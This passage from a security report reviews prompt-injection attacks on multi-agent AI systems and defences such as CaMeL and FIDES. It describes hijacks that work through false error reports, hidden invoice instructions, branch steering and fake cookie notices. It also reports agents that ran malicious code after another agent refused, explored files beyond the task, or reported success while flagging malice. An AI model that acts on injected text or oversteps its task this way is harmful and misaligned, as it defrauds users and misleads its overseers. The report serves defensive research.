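The paper's headline range, 45% to 64%, comes from the last column, where four of the five averages don't match the results beside them. For the three AutoGen orchestrators, the paper seems to have swapped the web averages with those from a second experiment, in which the malicious text was in a local file. The averages printed for each experiment equal the means of the other's results. The swap doesn't explain MetaGPT's smaller discrepancy. The paper's text supports the figures for individual models. It says Magentic-One with Gemini 1.5 Pro was slightly more likely to fall for the attack than to read a harmless web page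 successfully, which fits the figures of 88% and 86%. If the individual figures are right, the range is about 49% to 77%, higher than the paper reports.

Three injection templates from earlier research succeeded far less often, at rates of 0% or 1%, though the paper gives no such baseline for Selector. The gap shows that resistance to known injection templates doesn't predict resistance to false status reports. The low rates don't show that injection in general fails against these systems, since a determined attacker would try more than three templates.

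When the user directly asked for the malicious code, systems running on GPT-4o never executed it and refused outright 72% of the time, yet the hijack succeeded in 58% to 90% of runs with the same model. The Gemini models complied with about 40% of direct requests, so their hijack results are weaker evidence that the attack gets around a model's refusals.

The attack's success also depended on its form. With AutoGen, the success rate fell to around 20% when one web page contained both the false error and the code, and to between 27% and 36% when the page was only an image of text. MetaGPT was very vulnerable to the main attack when it used the GPT models, but it almost never ran the code from a local file.

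### Why a preset order didn't help

Round-Robin had the highest average vulnerability of the five orchestrators after correction, even though it doesn't use a model to choose which agent goes next. This seems to contradict the previous section's case for fixed workflows.

But Round-Robin fixes only the order in which the agents take turns, and each agent's model still determines what it does with its turn. The code-running agent gets a turn in every cycle, so an attacker doesn't need to trick another agent into calling it. The false error only has to influence what the code-running agent runs. In the paper's notation, the attack changes the agents' actions but not their sequence.

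A fixed workflow like the one built for the accounts assistant also specifies the actions. Its fourth step compares an invoice with a purchase order, and no text in the invoice can make that step run a program instead. NVIDIA's levels are useful here because they place systems with cycles at Level 3, so Round-Robin counts as fully autonomous despite its regular order. A vendor's assurance that its agents run "in a fixed sequence" therefore doesn't establish that the code also fixes what each agent may do.

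### When one agent refuses and the system continues

Some of the most worrying runs involved agents that recognised the danger. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote some, with a comment warning not to run it, and the code-running agent ran it on its next turn.

In one CrewAI run, the orchestrator reasoned that running the file might be unsafe and decided to find a safe way to read it. It practised on a dummy file, concluded that this wasn't the file the user wanted, and ran the real one. In several other CrewAI runs, the coding agent identified the code as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but reported success in its coordination message to the orchestrator.

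These runs show how a refusal can fail to stop a system, but not how often, because the paper describes them without counting them. One agent's refusal reaches the others as another obstacle, and an orchestrator that is good at getting around obstacles may get around this one. For a refusal to hold, the orchestration layer has to treat it as a reason to stop the run, or at least to ask a person.

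In another AutoGen run, the user asked about a harmless file. After describing it, the system explored the rest of the folder on its own, found a malicious file and ran it. A cap on the number of steps, or ordinary code that decided when to stop, might have prevented this.

### How far the results carry

These models date from 2024, and the researchers ran them in a laboratory with near-default settings. They did not test defences or highly customisable frameworks meant for businesses, whose developers may add their own restrictions. The system read the hostile page in every run of the main attack, whereas a real attacker would first have to get an agent to read it.

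The severity of a hijack also depends on the system's tools. A hijacked system can run malicious code only if one of its agents runs code, and the accounts assistant has no such agent. But a hijack can also steal data, as in an attack the researchers tested on CrewAI that collected personal data and sent it out. With GPT-4o as the orchestrator, the version that began from a local file succeeded in 37% or 65% of runs, depending on the sub-agents' model. With the weaker GPT-4o mini as the orchestrator, it succeeded in 23% or 42%. Triedman and colleagues suggest that stronger orchestrators carry out multi-step attacks more reliably. If so, a more capable model increases the risk unless it also becomes better at resisting false reports.

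### How well current models resist injection

Models have since become much harder to inject. The most detailed public figures come from system cards, the documents in which developers report their tests of a new model. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, on a benchmark it built with the security firm Gray Swan, British and American government institutes and other developers. It contains 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which its makers selected because they worked on several models.

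A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, the most resistant non-Anthropic model tested. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, testing its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have included safeguards.

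Anthropic acknowledges that testing against a fixed set of attacks can make a model look more secure than it is. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have found that their recent models score close to the maximum on older tests. Anthropic retired one benchmark for this reason, and OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company trained to find weaknesses the usual tests no longer reveal.

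Anthropic therefore also tests its models against attackers that refine their methods. The figures below are for Opus 5 with extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before it acts. In the coding and computer use tests, the safeguards are probes that scan tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. The browser test adds a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls.

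| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success | The same, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browser use | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

Later models seem to have kept these gains. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test the company reported. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 also largely matched the company's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, though it did worse than the larger Claude models on a Gray Swan benchmark.

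Less information is available about OpenAI's models. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for that model as 99.99% robustness to direct injection and 97.13% to indirect injection, which means about one indirect attack in 35 succeeded. These figures can't be compared with Anthropic's because the companies used different tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier model, which failed rarely against direct attacks but more often against attacks through tools and outside content. The results for indirect attacks matter more here because agents depend on tools and outside content.

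Newer models aren't always more robust to attacks. Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agent settings, although its safeguards closed the gap. Robustness can also vary by setting. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded against Claude Mythos 5 in 0.45% of coding attempts but 29.7% of browser attempts. An office that tests its assistant with one model should test it again after an upgrade or if the assistant starts using a browser.

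### A low average is not a guarantee

The coding result for Opus 5 looks safer when measured per attempt than per scenario. About one in 180 attempts succeeded, but an attacker with 200 attempts got through in 13 of the 40 scenarios, almost a third.

If every attempt had the same chance of success, p, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

```
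1 − (1 − p)^k
```

If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, p = 0.56%, then k = 200 attempts per scenario would be expected to break about 67% of the scenarios, or 27 of the 40. The attacker broke 13 and failed on all 200 attempts in each of the others, so the successes must have been concentrated in fewer scenarios, some of them considerably weaker than the average suggests. When a company deploys an agent, its combination of tools, instructions and documents may resemble the strong scenarios or the weak ones, and the company can't tell which from the overall success rate.

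The effect of repeated attempts is clearer in earlier models. On an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. In a graphical desktop environment, the success rate rose from 17.8% at the first attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. Safeguards lowered the latter figure to 57.1%.

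Whether 200 attempts is realistic depends on the deployment. Anthropic calls its test deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the target's set-up and risk detection with each attempt. But Gray Swan's coding attacker was trained against older models, and one trained against Opus 5 itself might do better. A supplier mailbox also accepts new messages all day, and its owner may not notice the failed attacks among them.

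An attacker can also spread attempts across many targets. Anthropic notes that one malicious text on a public web page can compromise any agent that processes it. If 10,000 agents read such a page and each has a 0.2% chance of following its malicious instructions, the attacker can expect about 20 successes, whether or not the attempts are independent.

A result of zero successful attacks also needs careful interpretation. Even if the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of what agents encounter, 0 out of 129 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Attackers don't choose their scenarios at random. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that a commissioned test of Claude Code's automatic safety check found no successful attacks in 72 scenarios, each run ten times, but that the researcher Johann Rehberger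 later succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of targeted attempts.

### Will better models make the architecture unimportant?

Some people in the field think the new results come close to solving prompt injection. Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic describing Opus 5 as "very hard to prompt inject successfully". The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, goes a little further. On this view, if models are about to stop following hostile text, restricting an agent's control flow will make it less useful while adding protection it no longer needs.

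This argument is stronger than it was a year ago. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, the attack success rate fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.7% for Opus 5. A company whose agent reads public pages and writes summaries for its own staff might reasonably accept a risk of that size.

However, the zero in the browser results depended on safeguards as well as the model. Without them, attackers succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios. That number fell to zero after Anthropic added one check on what enters the model and another on the tool calls that leave it. Both checks are part of the orchestration layer, because they sit outside the main model and affect what it receives or which of its requests go ahead. The best evidence that agents can do without architectural defenses therefore comes from a system that used two of them. These two checks rely on trained classifiers, so they have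 error rates too, unlike a rule in ordinary code that blocks payment until the purchase order has been read.

Anthropic's injection tests cover coding, computer use and browser use, but the company doesn't report a separate result for false status reports between agents, the weakness Triedman and colleagues found. Anthropic had another model, Mythos 5, review a draft of its alignment assessment. The review cited preliminary signs that Opus 5 can pass sub-agents' claims on to users without verifying them, and recommended that Anthropic acknowledge its limited coverage of multi-agent settings. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and plans to analyse such settings in future. Opus 5 may well resist false reports much better than GPT-4o did, but its injection scores can't establish that, because GPT-4o's systems also had near-zero injection scores on the templates of the time and were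 still vulnerable to false reports.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) argues, consistent with this evidence, that prevention is impossible in general but that blocking is getting much better in specific cases. A designer who accepts this can choose defenses for each tool separately. A resistant model may be enough where a successful attack would produce a poor summary. Where an attack would send money or delete records, even one success in several hundred attempts is too many if outsiders can keep trying. In those cases it makes sense to put the dangerous step out of the attacker's reach, for example by fixing the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted.

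A model that resists prompt injection is useful even when the plan is fixed, because hidden text can still distort the total a model extracts or the summary it writes for the clerk.

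## Fixing the plan before untrusted content is read

One group of designs limits what an attacker gains when a model follows hostile text, on the assumption that this will sometimes happen. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state the principle behind these designs. Once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action, meaning one with harmful side effects, such as leaking a file or changing a record. The agent's output must also be safe for the person or system that uses it next, so a summary shouldn't contain a link that leaks data or text that misleads another agent.

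Taken literally, this principle would make the accounts assistant useless, because an invoice is supposed to lead to a payment. A workable design uses the invoice to determine a few narrow points, such as whether the totals match, but not others, such as which account receives the money.

### Patterns that separate reading from acting

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They describe six patterns for agents with narrower jobs and apply them to ten example applications. The examples are design exercises, without measured attack rates.

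The simplest pattern is the action selector, in which a model translates the user's request into one of several preset actions. A shop's chatbot might fetch a link to the customer's last order or send the customer to the password settings. The model never sees the result of the action, so text returned by a tool can't influence it. But the chatbot can't discuss what it has fetched or handle a request that its designers didn't foresee.

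Plan-then-execute lets the model see results but not change its list of actions. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, the model commits to reading the calendar and then emailing the schedule to the boss's address. A hostile calendar entry can't add a recipient, although it can rewrite the body of the email. The agent can no longer choose a step based on an earlier result. The protection also depends on which tools are in the plan. If the plan includes finding and moving files, and hostile text can influence which files are moved and where, the agent might move confidential files to a public drive.

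The map-reduce pattern gives each document to a separate model that has no dangerous tools and can return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no. A second step combines the answers. If an agent is looking for this month's invoices in a folder, a hostile file can cause the model to label it as an invoice but can't affect how the agent treats the other files. An attacker could get the same result by submitting a real invoice. The second step receives only the restricted answers, so it loses all other information in the documents and can't make comparisons that require reading two documents together.

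In the dual-model pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model receives the user's instructions, makes a plan and calls tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary code stores the quarantined model's answer in a variable, which the privileged model can pass to a tool without seeing its contents. This keeps untrusted text away from the model that controls the tools, but it doesn't make the answer in the variable safe. If the quarantined model drafts a reply, hostile text can still make it include confidential details or instructions aimed at the recipient's own assistant. And because the privileged model can't see the text, it can't adapt to anything surprising in it.

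In code-then-execute, the model writes a complete program, which can include branches, loops and calls to quarantined models. This allows more flexible plans than a list of actions, but hostile text can still corrupt the values the program handles. The model also has to foresee every case the program will encounter.

The sixth pattern, context minimisation, deals mainly with hostile text in the user's own request. When a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote, the model turns the request into a database query. The system deletes the request before the model writes its answer, so a hidden demand for a large discount can't affect the quote. The drawback is that the answer can't reflect the customer's other remarks.

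Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns, but their software-engineering example shows that a strict combination can make an agent less useful. In the safest version they consider, a quarantined model reads outside documentation and converts it into a formal description of the available functions, with method names limited to, say, 30 characters. It would be hard to get an injection through this conversion. But the coding agent never receives the explanations and worked examples, which are often what a programmer needs most.

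### How CaMeL works

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) combines the dual-model and code-then-execute patterns and adds checks on data. Debenedetti and colleagues, working with Google DeepMind, introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the original system's three main parts and extends it with rules about the order of steps.

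The first part, the privileged model or planner, receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python before any tool has run. The program calls the second part, the quarantined model, like any other function. For example, it may call this model to extract a name from an email or summarise a document. The quarantined model has no tools and returns a value in a format the program specifies.

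The third part is an interpreter, ordinary software that runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls. It tags every value with the value's sources and a list of who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the tool, its arguments and their tags, then allows or refuses the call.

### A malicious invoice in CaMeL

Suppose the clerk types, "Check the latest invoice from the supplier on order 2210 and prepare the payment if it matches." The planner might write the following program:

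```
# Plan, written from the clerk's request alone
order    = get_order(2210)                          # source: company records
supplier = get_supplier(order.supplier_id)          # source: company records
email    = latest_email(sender=supplier.address)    # source: outsider
invoice  = quarantined_model(email.attachment,
             return={quantity: number, total: number})   # source: outsider

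if invoice.quantity == order.quantity and invoice.total == order.total:
    prepare_payment(supplier.account, order.total)
else:
    tell_clerk("The invoice does not match order 2210.")

# Policy, run by the interpreter before prepare_payment
allow only if account and amount both come from company records
```

An attacker who has broken into the supplier's mailbox sends an invoice with hidden instructions in its text for the assistant to email the company's supplier list to an outside address and pay the invoice into a new account.

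The planner has already finished and never sees the attachment. Even if the quarantined model follows the hidden text completely, it has no tools and can return only two numbers. The program has no line that emails a supplier list, so the first instruction has no effect. The second fails too, because the program takes the account number from the supplier's record.

The attacker does control the two numbers. If they match the order, the interpreter drafts a payment of the order's own total to the account on record. If they don't, the clerk receives a message about the mismatch.

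The policy matters when the planner writes a worse program. The program might get the account number on the invoice from the quarantined model and pass it to the payment tool, the same mistake that exposed the fixed workflow to a forger. The steps would run in the usual order, but the account number would be tagged as coming from an outsider, so the interpreter would block the payment. Similarly, the tag for permitted readers can stop a program from emailing the supplier list to someone who isn't allowed to see it.

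The company also has to choose how strict the policy should be. In the program above, both payment arguments come from company records, but the invoice determines whether the run reaches the payment line. A stricter policy could count this as outside influence and refuse every payment in this program, including legitimate ones.

### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL makes two separate promises, one about the sequence of steps and one about data. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, define the first, control-flow integrity, as follows. A control-flow plan is a program, specified in advance, that determines which tools run and in what order, given the values that the tools return. An agent has control-flow integrity if its run stays within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as descriptions of the tools. In short:

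```
plan = planner(request, tool descriptions)
run  = plan(untrusted data)
```

Untrusted data appears only in the second line of the program for order 2210, so it can influence which of the program's two paths a run takes but can't add a third.

The second promise is that the interpreter enforces the company's policies on every tool call. Without policies, CaMeL still protects the sequence of steps but doesn't restrict the values in them.

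Both promises rest on assumptions. The request has to be free of untrusted text, because a clerk who pastes part of an email into it passes that text to the planner. The system prompt and tool descriptions have to be trustworthy, and so do the records that the company tags as its own. The interpreter has to track values correctly, and the policies have to express what the company wants. CaMeL also doesn't guarantee a good plan. If the planner leaves out the step that compares the quantities, the interpreter will run the program without it.

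Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, question whether CaMeL's interpreter tracks values correctly. They point out that CaMeL has no formal proof of soundness and describe two ways it can leak secrets. In the first, a secret determines whether a program runs a line that changes a variable. If the program skips the line, the unchanged variable reveals something about the secret, but CaMeL still treats the variable as public because it updates tags only on the branch it takes. The second leak comes from the code around the interpreter, which retries after a failure. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest.

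An outsider can't write the program, so either gap could probably be exploited only if the planner wrote a vulnerable program by accident or because of a tainted request. The gaps weaken the claim that CaMeL is provably secure more than they weaken the case for using it. Because of them, the data tags deserve less confidence than the separation of the two models, which is simple enough to check by reading the design.

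### False data and branch steering

A fixed plan still leaves the attacker two kinds of influence. One is to put false data into a correct plan. Suppose the program for order 2210 also emailed the supplier about mismatches, and it gave the quarantined model both the order and the invoice so the model could write the message. Hidden text in the invoice could then make the model include confidential prices from the order. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that such data can be encoded in non-printing characters, so even a careful person approving the email would see nothing wrong.

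The other is to choose among branches that the plan already contains, which researchers call branch steering. Suppose a supplier has delivered 14 of 40 chairs. Its invoice correctly lists 14, but hidden text makes the quarantined model return 40 and the full total. Those figures match the order, so the program takes the branch that drafts a payment for all 40. Control-flow integrity still holds, because the planner wrote that branch.

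The supplier could also have written 40 on the invoice, but hidden text serves the attacker better because a clerk who opens the invoice later will find a correct document. The best protection is to ensure that no branch does serious damage when an outsider chooses it. Here the office could have the program compare the invoice with the company's own delivery record before preparing a payment, which would expose the fraud in either case.

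### Results on AgentDojo

Most measurements of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary user tasks in four simulated settings (office work, Slack messaging, banking and travel) and 35 attacker goals. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted it to systems in which a coordinator delegates to sub-agents, and ran 949 attacked tasks for each model and set-up. They switched off CaMeL's policies, so their results reflect only the effect of protecting control flow.

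The average attack success rate across five models fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% when every agent used it. The rate fell most for GPT-4.1, from 36.1% to 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 24.6% to 0.4%. All the remaining successful attacks happened where one agent passed untrusted text to another as part of an instruction, a delegation problem that CaMeL wasn't designed to handle.

CaMeL had few attacks to prevent on the newer models. Without it, attacks succeeded in 1.5% of runs against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and in none against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues don't take this as evidence that GPT-5.5 is immune. AgentDojo has the weakness of any fixed set of attacks, as Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*. It can show that CaMeL helps a weak model, but it gives little indication of how much CaMeL adds to a strong one.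 The case for using CaMeL with a strong model therefore depends on the guarantee rather than on the benchmark results.

On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance work, CaMeL without policies reduced task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, the average reduction was 13.4 points.

Policies can reduce the number of completed tasks much further. Nikolaou and colleagues ran AgentDojo without any attacks, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and CaMeL with its policies switched on. CaMeL completed 49 of the 97 tasks. In 22 others, the plan ran but didn't do what the user wanted, which a better planner would probably improve. In at least 17 more, the policies blocked the plan. Garby and colleagues found that switching on the policies halved the number of banking tasks that CaMeL completed. There are only 16 banking tasks,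 so the exact proportion is uncertain, but payments are also where a company would most want policies.

These results make it hard to give a single figure for how much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness. Fixing only the sequence of steps causes a moderate loss, which seems to shrink as models improve. If the system must also control data strictly, it will refuse much of its legitimate work unless its policies are written to fit the job.

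CaMeL also requires one-off documentation work. An ordinary agent can call a tool and read the result, but CaMeL's planner has to write code for results it will never see. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of the return format to every tool before CaMeL worked reasonably well.

### Planning for a screen the planner can't see

Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing seem poorly suited to a fixed plan. A tool that fetches an order always returns an order, but a click might open a form, a warning or a cookie notice, so the agent normally looks at the screen again before its next action.

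Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, tried to plan for all this in advance. Their planner never sees the screen. It writes a program with a branch for each situation it expects, and a quarantined vision model looks at the screen while the program runs. The program follows a repeated cycle called Observe-Verify-Act:

```
view = vision_model("Describe the current screen")
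if verify(view, "a cookie notice is visible"):
    click(vision_model("Find the button that closes the notice"))
```

The vision model describes the screen, a second quarantined check returns true or false, and the interpreter follows the matching branch. The planner's standing instructions cover routines common to most tasks, such as closing cookie notices or recovering from a failed click.

The resulting programs averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches for a computer task, compared with 4.9 calls and 3.7 branches for AgentDojo. About half of the plan consisted of fallbacks that a given run never used, but they were still worth including. On 60 tasks, an agent with a generic version of CaMeL succeeded on 11 within three attempts, while the same agent with Observe-Verify-Act succeeded on 35.

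Foerster and colleagues tested their system on OSWorld, a benchmark of realistic tasks in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. They report that it keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance, counting the best of five attempts. The table shows results for a single attempt. Each agent's task set has as many tasks as that agent solved without isolation.

| Agent | Tasks solved without isolation | Still solved in one attempt | Still solved in the best of five |
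|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 28.4% | 56.9% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 76 | 28.9% | 63.2% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 41.7% | 65.0% |

The best-of-five score is a fair measure only if something can recognise the successful attempt and the failed ones do no harm. That may be true when an agent is changing a font, but repeated attempts at a payment could do harm. For payments and similar work, the single-attempt figure is closer to what a user would get. By that measure, the isolated agent lost more than two-thirds of the tasks that Claude had solved.

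The claimed improvement of up to 19% for small models also needs caveats. On the whole benchmark, UI-TARS alone scored 24.4%, while the isolated version scored 29.0% when given the best of three attempts. Both scores include 30 tasks that OSWorld counts as successes by default. Without those tasks, the isolated version scored 15.0% in one attempt, against about 17.7% for UI-TARS alone. The isolated version also used a much larger planning model. Foerster and colleagues found that the choice of planner affected performance more than the choice of agent, so newer planners may do considerably better than the 2025 models used in these tests.

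Token use rose modestly, to 1.88 times that of the undefended agent. The researchers also tried Fides, another dual-model system, which calls the planner again after every step but hides the tool results from it. Fides did about as well but used 29.6 times as many tokens, because it sent the planner the full history each time.

Screen-operating agents are more exposed to branch steering than the accounts assistant is. Their plans routinely close cookie notices, so Foerster and colleagues placed a false notice inside an advertisement. The vision model took it for a real one, and the program clicked through to a website the attacker had chosen. Comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying structure stopped this attack for simple banners but not for interactive ones. A second model that checked the first also struggled to tell false notices from real ones without blocking legitimate clicks.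 In another attack, small changes to an advertisement's pixels got past both models.

Policies are little help here, because a click at certain coordinates doesn't have a clear meaning the way a call to a payment tool does. Foerster and colleagues left policies out of their tests for this reason. A company that can either give an agent a payment tool or let it operate the bank's website should therefore prefer the tool, even if the website needs no programming.

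An attack that depends on several coordinated deceptions, such as one that diverts a transfer of funds, is harder to carry out than one that exploits a routine step. A person can also inspect a complete plan before the run begins, which isn't possible when the agent decides its steps as it goes.

### When the plan has to change

The main objection to fixed plans is that many useful tasks require an agent to change its plan after reading something. Xiang and colleagues point out that even a harmless error, such as a missing software component, can break a fixed plan. Nobody can know beforehand which files an agent will need to read or run when it debugs a program. The failing bank connection in the accounts office example poses the same difficulty.

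They also argue that AgentDojo makes fixed plans look better than they are, because only six of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or policies. This seems to conflict with the finding by Peters-Gill and colleagues that most of CaMeL's failed tasks came from committing to a plan before seeing the data. The likely explanation is that the planner can fail even when a task could be planned in advance. For example, a fixed program could handle an invoice that covers two orders, but only if the planner anticipates that case before seeing the invoice.

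A fixed plan can also continue when it should stop. In several of the maintenance tasks, a sub-agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones instead. The coordinator's program didn't check for this and used the substituted data. In the accounts office, this would be like comparing an invoice with the wrong order.

One option is to write more branches in advance. The OSWorld results show that this works better than one might expect, but that plans grow quickly. A planner could cover the common causes of a failed bank connection. Any other cause would stop the program, which is safe but leaves the clerk with the hard part of the job.

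The assistant can also ask the user. It reports that the invoice seems to cover a second order, the clerk types a new request, and the planner writes a new program from it. The clerk's request is trusted input, so the guarantee still holds as long as the clerk checks the second order instead of copying from the invoice. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think confirmation suits an email assistant on a desktop computer, where the user can read each draft, but works less well through a voice interface. For a coding agent, constant requests for approval would defeat the purpose of automating the work.

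Xiang and colleagues consider human input necessary for some tasks, however capable the model is. If a user asks for a summary of "urgent" emails, only the user knows what counts as urgent, so even a perfect model would need the user's input. They also give models a limited role: a model could judge whether a proposed change to the plan looks malicious, as long as it receives only a structured description of the change and not the outside text that prompted it. A model that reads the raw text can be manipulated by the same injection as the agent it is supposed to protect.

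A third reply is to make a new plan from trusted information only. *Kaer* (2026) describes a multi-agent system that does this. A trusted orchestrator runs one subtask at a time and asks the planner for a new plan only when a subtask fails. The planner receives one of a fixed set of templates instead of the failing agent's own explanation, alongside trusted information such as the user's task, the policies and the current plan. This closes the channel that Triedman and colleagues exploited with false error reports.

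The choice of template still gives a malicious agent some influence. With eight templates, for example, each failure would let it choose one of eight messages, and three failures would allow 512 combinations. *Kaer* acknowledges that a series of small repairs could add up to an arbitrary plan, so the orchestrator accepts a new plan only if it satisfies every policy. The templates also hide useful details. A planner that learns that a component is missing, but not which one, may not be able to fix the problem.

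The replies are most convincing for jobs like those of the accounts assistant. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider it very unlikely that an email assistant's choice of steps should depend on untrusted data, so a flexible enough plan would barely limit it. The replies are less convincing for software development, where an agent often has to follow instructions that a stranger wrote, such as a guide to installing a package. Xiang and colleagues note that people also follow such guides without checking them. When a user asks an agent to do whatever a document says, the agent can't write its plan before reading the document.

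## Enforcing rules on steps and data while the agent runs

An agent that has to read a document before it can plan needs to choose its steps as it goes. The orchestrator can allow this and still refuse particular choices. The model proposes a step, and ordinary code tests the proposal against a rule before anything happens. This test is a policy check. CaMeL's interpreter runs policy checks on a fixed program, but they also fit a model-directed loop:

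```
step = choose_next(view)              # the model may propose anything
if allowed(step, labels, history):    # ordinary code decides
    result = run(step)
else:
    result = "refused"                # or ask a person, or end the run
```

The rule can depend on where the step's data came from or on which steps have already run. The code can also hold a step until a person approves it.

### Labels for trust and secrecy

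Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and updates the label whenever the data mixes with other data. Computer scientists have worked on the idea since the 1970s. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES.

A FIDES label has two parts. Integrity is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and confidentiality is the set of people who may read the data. When the system combines values, it also combines their labels. This operation is called a join and has the symbol ⊔:

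```
integrity:        T ⊔ T = T      T ⊔ U = U      U ⊔ U = U
confidentiality:  S1 ⊔ S2 = S1 ∩ S2      # people who may read both
result:           label(y) = label(x1) ⊔ ... ⊔ label(xn)
                  # where y comes from x1 ... xn
```

A result is therefore untrusted if any of its inputs is untrusted, and only people allowed to read every input may read the result. The same rule applies to a model's answer. Since nobody can tell exactly which sentences in the model's context shaped the answer, it gets the joined label of everything in that context.

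Before a tool call, the system can apply two checks:

```
consequential call f(a1 ... an):     allow only if f and every ai are trusted
call that sends a to recipients R:   allow only if R ⊆ readers(a)
```

Here f is the model's choice of tool, which has its own label. The second check alone wouldn't stop hostile text from causing a payment, but it would limit who could receive confidential data.

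### One payment, with and without FIDES

Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to prepare the payment for order 2210 if the latest invoice matches. The table tracks the label of the planning model's context, first in a basic loop where the model reads everything and then in FIDES. As in the researchers' tests, FIDES hides data here based only on the data's integrity label.

| Step | Label of the new data | Context in a basic loop | Context in FIDES |
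|---|---|---|---|
| Read the clerk's request | Trusted, anyone | Trusted, anyone | Trusted, anyone |
| Fetch the order and supplier record | Trusted, staff | Trusted, staff | Trusted, staff |
| Open the invoice | Untrusted, staff and supplier | Untrusted, staff | Trusted, staff |
| Learn whether the invoice matches | Untrusted, staff | Untrusted, staff | Untrusted yes or no, staff |
| Prepare the payment | | Refused | Allowed, if the policy accepts a yes or no |

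The basic loop blocks the payment even when the invoice is legitimate, because the model proposed it after reading untrusted text. The context keeps its untrusted label for the rest of the run, so the assistant can't make any other consequential call in that run.

As in the dual-model pattern, FIDES stores the invoice in a variable that the planning model can't read. But it hides only data that would raise the context's label, so the planning model can still read the order. The planning model then has a quarantined model compare the invoice with the order and restricts the answer to yes or no. FIDES records this restriction in the label, and the company can allow one untrusted yes-or-no answer to influence a payment. As in the CaMeL example, hidden text could change the answer but not the account or the amount.

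The confidentiality part of the label matters if the assistant writes to the supplier about a mismatch. A message that draws on both the order and the invoice can go only to people allowed to read both, which here means staff. The check therefore blocks the message to the supplier, even if hidden text has caused the model to include confidential prices.

### When labels restrict nearly everything

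In the basic loop, labels can only become more restrictive, and in a long run restrictive labels can end up covering almost all the data. This problem is called label creep. Costa and colleagues measured its effect on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack, and the last column is the unweighted mean of the four settings.

| Planner | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Mean |
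|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more of the tasks than the basic planner under the same checks. However, it completed about 34 points fewer than an agent with no checks, a loss that is hard to call "modest", as their conclusion does. With the stronger model o1, FIDES's lead over the basic planner grew to 16 points, largely because o1 made better use of variables. Some failures were unavoidable under the policy. Several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the checks are designed to prevent.

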